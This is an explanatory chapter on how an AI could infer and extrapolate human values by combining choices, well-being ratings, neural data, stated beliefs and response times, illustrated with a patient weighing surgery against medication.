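Here $h(t)$ is how the person feels at time $t$, and $T$ is when the outcome ends. Predicted utility is what the person expects to feel. If Ana chooses medication because she expects to be content on it but is then miserable, her decision utility and predicted utility for life on medication are high, but its experienced utility is low.

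People often predict badly how events will affect their happiness. *Ecological Engineering*, a paper on how people could reshape their surroundings to reach their goals, explains that this happens because they get used to good and bad changes more than they expect. Its main example is money. People try hard to earn more, which the paper takes as evidence that they expect a higher income to make them happier, but above a certain level extra income makes little difference to their happiness.

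If people chase money only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy, measures of experienced utility are very useful for extrapolation. They would show what people would choose if they could predict their own feelings, and an AI could act on that. But inferring this expectation from the fact that people chase money assumes that they choose whatever they think will make them happiest.

### Whether people choose what they expect to make them happier

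Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this assumption on 2,699 people: patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. They asked people which of two options they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them greater well-being. In one pair, one job paid \$80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, and the other paid \$140,000 but left time for only six.

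Both questions are about the future as the respondent imagines it. If somebody overestimates how much they would enjoy the money, the error should affect both answers, so a bad forecast can't explain a difference between them.

The answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but when they disagreed, they mostly did so in one direction:

| First option or second | Respondents | Same option for both questions | First for well-being, second for choice | Second for well-being, first for choice |
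|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | National sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Family or money | Students | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| Education or social life | Students | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Interest or career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The figures for students leave out those who expected no difference in well-being. The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method, since little apart from enjoyment should matter there, and the few reversals went both ways. In all seven scenarios that offered more money in exchange for something else, people favoured the money more often when asked what they would choose than when asked what would make them happier. So people's pursuit of income is weaker evidence of what they expect to make them happier than *Ecological Engineering* suggests.

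Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. The students' own happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in their choices, the other eleven aspects without happiness explained 21 per cent, and all twelve together explained 41 per cent. A one-point advantage in happiness, on a seven-point scale, went with a rise of 0.46 points in the tendency to choose an option. The rise was 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the happiness of one's family, and 0.06 for social status. Happiness was by far the best single predictor, though the other aspects mattered more in the scenarios that resembled important decisions in a student's life.

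The reversals could be mistakes or products of the questionnaire. Only 7 per cent of the students said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they might regret them. Some respondents may have given different answers because they thought that two questions called for two answers. When each person answered only one of the questions, the average gap between the share favouring an option in the choice question and in the well-being question fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4, so about two thirds of it remained. But the choices were imaginary, and people may not know what they would do with a real job offer.

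### Prestige and happiness in medicine

The same four economists therefore looked for a real, high-stakes decision. Graduating medical students in the United States rank the hospital programmes where they want to train, and a central system matches them to places in a way that gives them almost no reason to misstate their preferences. *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings and before they knew the results. The students rated their top four programmes from 1 to 100 for how happy they would feel on a typical day, how satisfied they would be with their lives, and where the programme would put them on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. They also rated nine features of each programme, including its prestige and location.

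The economists then estimated how much weight each feature had in the students' choices and in their expected well-being. Six of the nine show the pattern:

| Feature | Choice | Happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Location | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
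| Appeal to partner | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Life seems worthwhile | 4.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

The weights work as differences in score do in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two programmes differ only in that one is 20 points more prestigious, a student will choose it with a probability of

$$\frac{e^{2.5 \times 0.2}}{e^{2.5 \times 0.2} + 1} = 0.62$$

The weight of 0.0 for happiness implies that the student is no more likely to expect to be happier there than at the other programme. The measures also imply different trade-offs. Students' choices imply that they would give up about 1.6 points of social life for a point of prestige ($2.5/1.6$), whereas on the ladder a point of prestige is worth only 0.3 ($0.9/3.2$).

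The happiness question covered only the years of training, and a student might accept a few hard years for a better life later. The economists therefore asked how happy the students expected to be in the first ten years of their careers, in the rest of their careers and in retirement. They combined these predictions with the one for the training years, using the weights that best fitted the students' choices. Leaving out ties, the combined measure was higher for the programme the student preferred in 69 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 per cent for the ladder, 77 per cent for life satisfaction and 71 per cent for happiness during training alone. The combined measure produces fewer ties, so the percentages don't cover exactly the same pairs, but adding up predicted feelings over a lifetime clearly does not reproduce the students' preferences.

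Ladder scores can predict the preferred programme four times out of five and still get the trade-offs badly wrong. This is possible because one programme is often better than another in most respects, and almost any set of weights will then rank it higher. That may be good enough to tell whether a policy has helped people. But an AI that extrapolates needs accurate weights, because it has to judge options that combine good and bad features in ways nobody has faced.

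UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, an account of this research for general readers, mentions that Kahneman eventually gave up on happiness. The studies show that questions about happiness leave out some of what people care about, and that questions asking people to evaluate their lives as a whole leave out less. They do not show that he was wrong to measure happiness.

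### What a seven means

Ratings of well-being are useful as utilities only if the steps on the scale are equal, so that a step from 3 to 4 is as large as a step from 5 to 6. Fabian et al. (2024) question a well-known reason for thinking that unequal steps hardly matter. In 2004, Paul Frijters and Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell found that researchers reached much the same conclusions about life satisfaction whether they treated the answers as equally spaced numbers or only as a ranking. But the usual method for rankings assumes that satisfaction itself follows a bell curve. If people's answers also follow a bell curve, this assumption already implies that the steps are equal. The two methods agree because they assume nearly the same thing, so their agreement is not good evidence of equal steps.

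Some people do not use the whole scale, but answer only with a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10. Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that less educated people do this more often. He argues that this has led researchers to underestimate how much income adds to life satisfaction, and that it helps explain the long-standing puzzle that education seems to add little to life satisfaction, or even reduce it, once researchers control for income.

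Different people may also give different numbers to the same level of well-being. To correct for this, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, added calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. In a sample of about 3,350 online workers, they found large differences in scale use, some of which correlated with characteristics such as age and sex. They describe each person's scale use with a shifter, for where it is centred, and a stretcher, for how widely the person spreads their answers.

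In a simple version, suppose the right answers to two calibration questions are 20 and 80, and Ana says 35 and 65. Her answers span 30 points instead of 60, so her stretcher is 0.5. Her shifter is 25, since $25 + 0.5 \times 20 = 35$. If she then rates her life on medication at 60, the corrected figure is $(60 - 25)/0.5 = 70$. Kaiser (2025), evaluating the paper for *The Unjournal*, called this a major innovation but thought the evidence needed more diverse and reliable samples. The correction assumes that Ana uses the scale the same way when rating her life as when answering the calibration questions.

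There is some evidence that people at least use a scale consistently over time. A commenter in *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2020 study by Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik. They used a German survey in which the same people had rated their satisfaction with life over many years. Participants had also chosen, from nine pictures, the line that best showed how their satisfaction had changed. Their choices matched their earlier ratings remarkably well. One explanation is that a 7 meant much the same to them throughout.

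Yudkowsky's rule about strong minorities and weak majorities needs a scale that means the same for everyone. Calibration questions bring us closer to such a scale, but they can only show that two people use numbers in the same way. They can't show whether two people with a corrected score of 70 are equally well off, because no calibration question has an objective answer that would settle this.

### Reading values from the brain

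Brain measurements seem to offer an alternative to questionnaires. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned people's brains while they looked at pictures of snacks without choosing anything. The same people later chose between snacks. The researchers built a model that related the brain responses to the choices, then used it to predict choices between new snacks and choices by new people. The predictions were accurate enough for them to conclude that the approach was feasible.

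This could help when choices are unavailable, but it doesn't provide an independent measure of value, because the researchers fitted the model to choices and judged it by how well it predicted them. If someone always picks crisps out of habit and wishes they didn't, a perfect version of the model would still predict crisps, so it would measure what Kahneman calls decision utility. To discover from a scan that someone's choices don't reflect what they value, we would already need to know which brain activity represents value, which we couldn't learn by matching activity to choices.

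Some neuroscientists think they know where to look for utilities over outcomes. In reinforcement learning, many programs have two parts, an actor that selects acts and a critic that estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an AI alignment post, argues that human values are largely the estimates of a similar critic in the brain, which works through dopamine. If a light always comes on before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse comes to release dopamine when it sees the light. If food follows only half the time, the mouse releases about half as much. The post extends this to people's most abstract values, arguing that someone who values freedom has a critic that responds to the idea of freedom. The post acknowledges that the best evidence comes from animals making simple predictions a few seconds ahead.

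Even the evidence from animals suggests that dopamine is a poor scale of utility, because the dopamine response depends on what the animal is used to as well as what it gets. Four pellets of food produce a large response in a mouse that has never received more than four, but only about four tenths of that response in a mouse that has recently received ten.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection. Heroin would strongly excite almost anyone's critic, but people who have never tried it, and never want to, do not secretly value it. The commenter argued that their aversion is stored in the actor, which has learned from a lifetime of other experiences, so examining only the critic would miss it. The author replied that when people think about heroin, they also imagine addiction and withdrawal, which the critic rates very badly. Both accounts fit the fact that most people avoid heroin.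 If the author is right, an AI could learn a person's values from the critic, provided that it described the consequences fully. If the commenter is right, the AI would also have to understand habits and plans the person has built up over many years.

The psychologists Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, doubt that the brain receives anything like the reward in a computer program. A video game awards points, but nothing in nature awards points for eating an apple. The animal has to work out how good the apple is, and the answer depends on its own condition. Juechems and Summerfield build on a theory in which an animal has a desired level for each of its needs, and an act is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to those levels:

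$$\text{reward} = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the desired state, $\theta$ the present state and $\theta'$ the state after the act. Suppose an animal is three units short of water and one unit short of food. Its distance from the desired state is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} = 3.16$. A unit of water reduces this to $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} = 2.24$, a reward of about 0.93, and a unit of food reduces it to 3, a reward of about 0.16. If the animal were three units short of food and one unit short of water, the two rewards would be swapped.

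Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form desired levels for things like financial security, health and moral worth. If they are right, a glass of water or a pay rise has no fixed value to a person. We could still assign utilities to more detailed outcomes, such as water when the person is thirsty, as Savage's theory requires. But an AI would do better to learn the desired levels, because it could use them to predict how the person's wants will change as their needs are met.

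### Several valuation systems

The brain may also calculate value in more than one way. According to a 2011 account by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, at least three systems contribute to choice.

The model-based system predicts what each act would lead to and evaluates the results, much as Savage's theory describes. The model-free system stores how well an act has turned out in the past, but not why. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and somebody then poisons the cheese. The rat would stop pressing once it knew about the poison if it relied on its model-based system, but would continue if it relied on its model-free system, because that system attached the value to pressing the lever rather than to the cheese. The Pavlovian system automatically makes animals approach things like food and withdraw from things like pain. In one experiment, food moved away when an animal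 approached and came closer when it retreated, yet the animals kept approaching the food.

Any of these systems could explain Ana's dislike of operations. She might have thought through the weeks of recovery. She might have had bad experiences in hospitals, and now feel that anything involving a hospital is bad. Or she might recoil from needles. Her refusal would be the same in all three cases, but she would probably want an AI to respect the first reason more than the other two.

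Muehlhauser saw an opportunity for extrapolation here. If people violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because three systems compete, the model-based system might have a coherent utility function of its own, hidden by the other two. He thought that on reflection he might accept this system's valuations as his values and reject the other systems' valuations as products of crude shortcuts that evolved because planning everything would take too much computation.

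Yudkowsky agreed that this would make CEV easier, which made him suspicious of it. He warned that love and friendship might belong to the systems that Muehlhauser wanted to discard. Others pointed out that much of what people enjoy is instinctive, so a world designed to suit their plans might not be much fun to live in. Natural selection also acted only on the systems' combined behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any one of them to be sensible alone. Muehlhauser himself noted that nobody knew how the systems interact, or whether the model-based one has a coherent utility function.

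The account also faces a problem that better neuroscience would not solve. A model-based system uses utilities to evaluate the results it predicts, but this doesn't explain where those utilities come from. If Ana plans her life around seeing her friends, her planning explains how she arranges to see them but not why seeing them is good, which may well involve the warmth she automatically feels towards them. So although separating the systems could show that Ana refuses surgery out of habit, it could not by itself give the AI a utility function for what she cares about.

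### Values as feelings attached to concepts

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), the AI researcher Kaj Sotala used some of the same science to define what an AI should look for. He begins with what he thinks preferences leave out. In one experiment, young children saw a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and knew they would get the treats on the tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats anyway. Their choices suggest that they prefer fewer treats, which is surely false.

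A utility function also does not distinguish wanting from liking, which can differ, as when an addict craves a drug they no longer enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other.

Sotala defines human values as concepts that the brain has come to associate with reward, so that people value the things those concepts describe for their own sake. He suggests that the brain records the association as affect, a positive or negative feeling attached to the concept. These feelings can change with a person's condition, as the value of water does with thirst. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they start to want it even before tasting it in that state. The feelings can also spread. Someone who fears snakes may start to avoid zoos, and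 later become anxious about any situation where a friend might suggest visiting one.

An AI using this definition would first learn what a person finds rewarding, including food, company and moral approval. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how they would come to value it. If two of their values conflicted, it could predict which they would favour after considering the matter from several sides. Sotala accepts that the result might depend on the order in which they considered things.

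He acknowledges that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, does not cover the evidence for several learning systems in the brain, and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher aims. He focuses on liking instead of wanting because he intuits that the values that matter most to people involve liking, and he says this needs more investigation.

Sotala's definition also does not settle whether Ana's dread of the anaesthetic is a value or a bias. It counts avoiding operations as one of her values, but the dread may have spread to operations from one frightening night in hospital as a child, just as the fear of snakes spread to zoos. An AI that knew exactly how she feels about everything would still have to find out whether she would keep the dread if she thought it over.

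### Which valuation extrapolation needs

An AI that extrapolates Ana's values needs her considered valuations, meaning how good she would judge each outcome to be if she understood what it was like. Her feelings matter to this judgement, but mostly as facts she can be wrong about.

Suppose Ana judges a life by her happiness and her control over it, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. She expects to score 60 on both if she stays on medication, so she values that life at 60. But other patients' reports show that people like her get used to the illness and reach 95 for happiness, while their control stays at 60. The corrected value of medication is $0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 60 = 81$. If she scores 100 on both after a full recovery and 0 on both after a failed operation, surgery is worth 90 at the true odds of a 90% chance of recovery, so she should have it. An AI that counted only experienced happiness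 would compare 95 with 90 and keep her on medication.

Well-being reports are the best source for the 95, since Ana's own forecast was badly wrong. They can't supply the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which represent how much happiness matters to her compared with control. The studies of students, which came closest to measuring such weights, estimated them from choices. A rating of her life as a whole would partly reflect her weights, as the ladder did for the medical students, but it would also reflect any false beliefs she held when she gave it.

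Cravings should count for less, because people often want to be rid of them. Benjamin and colleagues asked some respondents which option they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28 per cent of cases. Answers to the second question are closer to a considered valuation than a brain scan or a happiness rating, although people gave them in a few seconds, using only what they already knew.

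## How the two kinds of data can be combined

Neither kind of data is enough to extrapolate Ana's values, so an AI has to use both. They are hard to compare because one consists of decisions, such as refusals, and the other of numerical ratings.

The standard solution is to treat both kinds of data as effects of the same causes. Ana's values and beliefs led her to refuse surgery, and her values also led her to rate life on medication at 60. For each combination of values and beliefs she might have, an AI can work out how likely she would be to act and answer as she did. It then assigns more probability to the combinations that make her refusal and rating more likely.

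### Four unknowns

To explain what Ana does and says, the AI needs to estimate four things:

- $u$, the utilities of the outcomes
- $p$, her probability that surgery would work
- $c$, the cost to her of being operated on, whatever the result
- $\beta$, how reliably she picks the option that is better by her own lights

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, connects them to the data:

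$$P(u,p,c,\beta \mid \text{data}) \propto P(u,p,c,\beta)\; P(\text{choices} \mid u,p,c,\beta)\; P(\text{ratings} \mid u)\; P(\text{stated beliefs} \mid p)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the two sides are proportional, so the AI has to rescale the results to add up to 1. The first factor on the right is the prior, which is the probability the AI gave each combination before it had any data about Ana. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, which is the probability that Ana would choose or answer as she did if a given combination were true.

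Her choices depend on all four unknowns, which is why so many explanations fit her refusal. A rating depends only on the utilities, and a stated belief depends only on her probability. Either one therefore lets the AI rule out some explanations of her choices.

The likelihood of a refusal comes from the same formula as in the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta$ added:

$$P(\text{refuses}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_{\text{medication}} - (100p - c))}}$$

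Here $100p - c$ is the value of surgery as Ana sees it. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably she takes the better option.

An AI that uses this method ends up with a range of possible values for Ana and a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) show in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* that an AI can use a distribution over reward functions to calculate how badly a plan might turn out and avoid plans that are good only if its best guess is right. Their program could draw 100,000 possible reward functions from such a distribution in five minutes on a laptop.

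### Updating on Ana's answers

Suppose the AI considers only the three explanations of Ana's refusal, thinks them equally probable, and sets $\beta$ at 0.1 per point of utility. If she has the odds wrong or is averse to the operation, she sees medication as 10 points better than surgery, so she refuses surgery with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$. If she is content on medication, the gap is 5 points and the probability is 0.62. Dividing each explanation's probability of refusal by the sum of all three gives a probability of 0.35 that she has the odds wrong, 0.35 that she is averse to the operation, and 0.30 that she is content on medication.

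Ana then rates life on medication at 60. Suppose the errors in her ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of her ratings fall within 10 points of the true value. If she were content on medication, the true value would be 95, and a rating of 60 would be 3.5 standard deviations too low, which is about 450 times less likely than a rating of 60 if the true value were 60.

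Finally, the AI asks her how likely surgery is to work. Her answers to this question have a standard deviation of 0.1.

| What the AI knows | Wrong about the odds | Content on medication | Averse to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| She refuses surgery | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| She also rates life on medication at 60 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| She also says that the chance of success is 0.5 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
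| Or she says that the chance is 0.9 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Ana's refusal is evidence about her preferences over acts, and her rating is evidence about her utilities over outcomes. Together they almost rule out the explanation that she is content, but the other two explanations remain equally probable and imply opposite treatments once she knows the true odds. Collecting either kind of evidence again would not help, since Ana would act and answer the same way under both explanations. Because her beliefs are also unknown, an AI can have both kinds of data and still not know what she would want if she were better informed.

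Asking about beliefs does not always show which explanation is right either. If Ana says 0.7, her answer is equally far from 0.5 and 0.9, so the two explanations remain equally likely. Probably neither is right. She may think the chance is 0.7 and count the operation itself as a loss of 20 points, which makes surgery worth $70 - 20 = 50$ to her. She would then refuse now but accept at the true odds, where surgery is worth $90 - 20 = 70$. A realistic model would therefore allow every value of $p$ and $c$, not just three combinations.

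The AI also has to decide when to stop asking. At the true odds, surgery is better than medication by 30 points if Ana has the odds wrong, but worse by 5 if she is content and by 10 if she is averse. With only her refusal to go on, the average is

$$0.35 \times 30 - 0.30 \times 5 - 0.35 \times 10 = 5.5$$

in favour of surgery. So an AI that simply maximised expected utility would recommend an operation to a woman who has just refused it and who, with a probability of 0.65, would still refuse it if she knew the odds. If it first asked her about the odds, it could recommend surgery only when she had them wrong, for an average gain of about $0.35 \times 30 = 10.5$. The question is worth about 5 points, far more than it costs to ask. Asking her to rate life on medication would be less useful for this decision, since an Ana who knows the odds refuses surgery whether she is content or averse. The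 rating would matter if somebody offered her a cure without an operation.

### Reward-rational choice

People give machines many kinds of evidence besides refusals and ratings, such as demonstrations, corrections, instructions and shutdowns. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a common way to express the likelihood of each. It treats everything a person does as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody has listed them, and assumes that the person tends to choose options with higher rewards.

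The method has two ingredients. One is the set of options $C$. The other is a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into something that has a reward, namely a course of events. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward function. (In this formula $c$ is an option and not the cost of an operation.) If a person compares two video clips, the options are the clips, each clip stands for itself, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

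The method is more useful for less obvious cases. A person who switches a robot off has chosen "off" over doing nothing. The method translates "off" into the robot standing still from that moment, and doing nothing into whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can infer that standing still was better, and can use this long afterwards. A row of shoes by the door is evidence too, because somebody preferred tidy shoes enough to arrange them.

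Jeon and colleagues also explain why taking feedback literally can mislead. Studies have found that people reward and punish a learner according to how well it does compared with what they expected. So a "+1" means the robot did at least as well as expected, and the robot would be wrong to treat it as a fixed amount of reward. Ratings may also depend on expectations. If Ana expected to be miserable on medication, her rating of 60 might partly reflect relief.

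To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

$$P(\text{all feedback} \mid r) = \prod_{i} \frac{e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c' \in C_i} e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c'))}}$$

Each piece of feedback $i$ has its own options, grounding and $\beta$. The robot can also use this formula to choose its next question, by calculating which kind of feedback is expected to give the most information about the reward. In simulations on small grids, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. People's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it probably thinks its whole plan is bad.

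The formalism makes no separate allowance for the person's beliefs. The designer chooses the grounding function, and the natural choice is what an option really leads to. Suppose an AI grounds "surgery" in a 0.9 chance of recovery, which is the true figure. It then assumes that Ana knew the odds, so it cannot explain her refusal by a mistake about them. Once she rates life on medication at 60, the only explanation left that doesn't involve dread is that she slipped when she refused an operation worth 90 to her, which has a probability of 0.05. The AI therefore becomes 94 per cent confident that she dreads surgery, even if she was only misled by an outdated leaflet. This is a mistake in applying the method, since the designer could ground each option in what the person expects, though that requires knowing what the person expects.

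### What later work changed

Later researchers have questioned each part of the formula. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

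Freedman and colleagues simulated several types of this error on grids where a robot had to reach a goal and avoid lava. In most cases the robot's plan did not change. The damage was greatest when the person and the robot each had some options that the other lacked, and only the robot knew about the best one. The robot could then treat the person's choice as a rejection of the best option and infer the opposite of what the person wanted. The same could happen to Ana if an AI knew about a newer, gentler operation that nobody had told her about, and assumed that she had turned it down.

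People may also choose in ways that no version of the formula describes. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) discusses how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some participants in an earlier study cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted how many features favoured each patient and ignored the size of the differences. If we fit a single weight per dependant to someone who cares only whether a patient has any, we will overestimate the difference between one dependant and five and underestimate the difference between none and one.

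Cousins and colleagues learn a model in two stages. The first stage represents how a person simplifies each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some". The second combines the simplified features into a choice. On kidney decisions, their models predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models and were easier to interpret. This matters for extrapolation because an AI that knew a person had only distinguished "none" from "some" could ask whether this was a considered view or a way to save effort.

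*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, and gives each type of feedback its own likelihood. A stop, for instance, becomes more probable as the robot's past mistakes accumulate. Earlier systems often trained a separate reward model on each type and then merged them, or added up the errors on each type with weights that the designers picked by hand. The likelihoods remove the need for hand-picked weights, but they contain assumptions about how noisy each type is, and these assumptions now determine how much each type influences the inferred reward.

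### Data of different quality

The $\beta$ in the formula represents the noise in each kind of data. Researchers often set it to 1 or another fixed value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether this does harm.

They found that overestimating $\beta$ is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose Ana accepts surgery in a moment of confusion, although it is worth 10 points less to her than medication. If $\beta$ is 0.1, she slips like this 27 per cent of the time, and an AI that assumes the correct $\beta$ learns little from one slip. An AI that assumed a $\beta$ of 1 would put the chance of such a slip at about 1 in 22,000, so it would conclude from a single slip that medication is not better for her. Underestimating $\beta$ leaves an AI less certain than it should be, but when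 people choose perfectly, their true values still fit the data as well as any others.

Ghosal and colleagues estimate $\beta$ by asking people to pursue a goal that the researchers already know and measuring how often they go wrong. In a study with seven people, demonstrating a route was hard because the controls were slippery, but comparing routes was easy. Fitting a separate $\beta$ to each kind of feedback improved what the program learned from the demonstrations. It helped most when the program chose which kind of feedback to request, because the fitted values accounted for how unreliable these people's demonstrations were. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people rarely made mistakes, but less informative when they often did, so the rule of starting with demonstrations does not hold for everyone.

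Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is in general. The simulations of biased people are more relevant to Ana. In them, fitting $\beta$ helped with people who thought only about the near future, but not with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Like the commuter's old map, optimism and pessimism push choices in a consistent direction, so an AI has to model beliefs separately instead of treating these errors as noise.

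Economists use a similar adjustment when they combine people's actual choices with their answers to hypothetical questions. Actual choices have real consequences but are often uninformative. If the faster bus always costs more, for example, nobody can tell how much of a commuter's choice is due to speed and how much to price. Hypothetical questions can vary speed and price separately and include buses that don't exist, but people may answer them carelessly.

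In a model like Bradley-Terry, choices reveal only $\beta$ multiplied by utility. If two sets of choices come from the same utilities but one is noisier, all the weights estimated from the noisier set will be smaller by the same proportion. Economists call this proportion a scale factor and estimate it together with the utilities. Here is an invented example:

| Source | Weight of a minute saved | Weight of a pound saved | Value of a minute |
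|---|---|---|---|
| Actual journeys | 0.06 | 0.30 | 20p |
| Hypothetical answers, only noisier | 0.03 | 0.15 | 20p |
| Hypothetical answers, with different values | 0.06 | 0.15 | 40p |

An economist can pool the noisier answers with the journeys after applying a scale factor of one half to the answers. No scale factor reconciles the last row with the first, because in that case the commuters value time differently when the question is hypothetical. Pooling therefore also tests whether the two sources measure the same thing.

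The medical students' choices of hospital programme and their expected happiness would fail this test, because a single scale factor would have to multiply the weight for social life by about two and the weight for prestige by zero. An AI that treated a happiness rating as a noisy measure of what the students wanted would average two different quantities. The model needs separate unknowns for how happy a student expects to be and for how much that happiness counts.

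### What response times add

Even with one kind of data, conclusions about how strongly people prefer things depend on assumptions about noise. The AI lowered its probability for the explanation that Ana is content from 0.33 to 0.30 only because it assumed that people make more mistakes when options are close in value.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2021) explains that if we assume nothing about the noise, we cannot even infer that people prefer what they usually choose. Suppose that tea is worth 1 point more than coffee to someone on 80 per cent of days, and 9 points less on the other 20 per cent. This person chooses tea four times out of five, but on average tea is worth $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point compared with coffee.

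The paper's solution is to record how long each choice takes. Psychologists have known for a long time that people decide faster when the options are further apart. On days when coffee is 9 points better, the person should choose it almost at once, and on the other days they should hesitate before choosing tea. If their choices of coffee are not unusually quick, this explanation must be wrong. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the person prefers tea, or is indifferent, whatever the noise looks like, if

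$$F_{\text{coffee}}(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_{\text{tea}}(t) \quad \text{for every time } t$$

Here $p$ is how often the person chooses tea, $F_{\text{tea}}(t)$ is the share of tea choices made within time $t$, and $F_{\text{coffee}}(t)$ is the share of coffee choices made within time $t$. In other words, for every $t$, the person chooses tea within time $t$ at least as often as coffee.

Response times can also show how strong a preference is. Assume that the noise is symmetric, so that the difference in value between two options is as likely to be a given amount above its average as below it. Ana chooses her medication over injections 80 per cent of the time. Let $d$ be the average value of the medication minus that of injections. The difference falls below 0 the 20 per cent of the time that she chooses injections, so by symmetry it rises above $2d$ equally often. She chooses medication faster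 when the difference is larger, so the choices above $2d$ are the fastest quarter ($20/80$) of her medication choices. The response time that separates this quarter from the rest is therefore how long she takes when the difference is exactly $2d$. The shorter this time, the larger $d$ must be.

Now suppose she chooses medication over a special diet 75 per cent of the time. The relevant share is $25/75$, or a third. If she makes a quarter of her choices of medication over injections within two seconds, and a third of her choices of medication over the diet within three seconds, then she ranks injections further below medication than the diet. The AI can infer that she prefers the diet to injections without seeing her choose between them. Average times would give the wrong measure, because the right percentile depends on how often she makes each choice.

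Economists who record response times can drop an assumption about noise, but they must assume instead that bigger differences in value lead to quicker decisions. The evidence for this is good in the laboratory but weaker for a decision like Ana's, which she makes once, over several weeks, and partly by waiting for her daughter to visit. Response times also measure how far apart the options seem to her. She would hesitate equally over surgery whether she had the odds wrong or dreaded the operation, because surgery is 10 points behind medication in both cases.

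### Peterson's two doubts

Some defenders of the ex post approach also want to combine different kinds of information. They suggest that a person who knows some of their preferences, probabilities and utilities can reason back and forth between them to work out the rest. Ana might know that surgery has a 0.9 chance of success and that she values life on medication at 60, but have no view about surgery. If she doesn't mind operations, she can work out that surgery is worth 90 to her and accept it. Peterson raises two doubts about this in his textbook.

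He thinks it may be too optimistic to expect people to have enough information to fill every gap. He is surely right if this means filling each gap exactly, but the Bayesian method doesn't require that. The AI can treat a gap as a range of possibilities and often act well without filling it. It can also use information that Ana doesn't have, such as how other patients in her position have felt.

The doubt remains when all the available data leave the same question open. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity about a reward function than either does alone if each rules out something the other allows. But they observe that most sources from the same environment seem to leave similar things open. Ana's refusal and her rating complement each other, since together they nearly rule out the explanation that she is content. But neither distinguishes a false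 belief from a dread of operations, so the ratio of the AI's probabilities for these two explanations stays the same as in its prior. If the AI initially thought dread was three times as likely as a false belief, it would still think so after seeing both the refusal and the rating.

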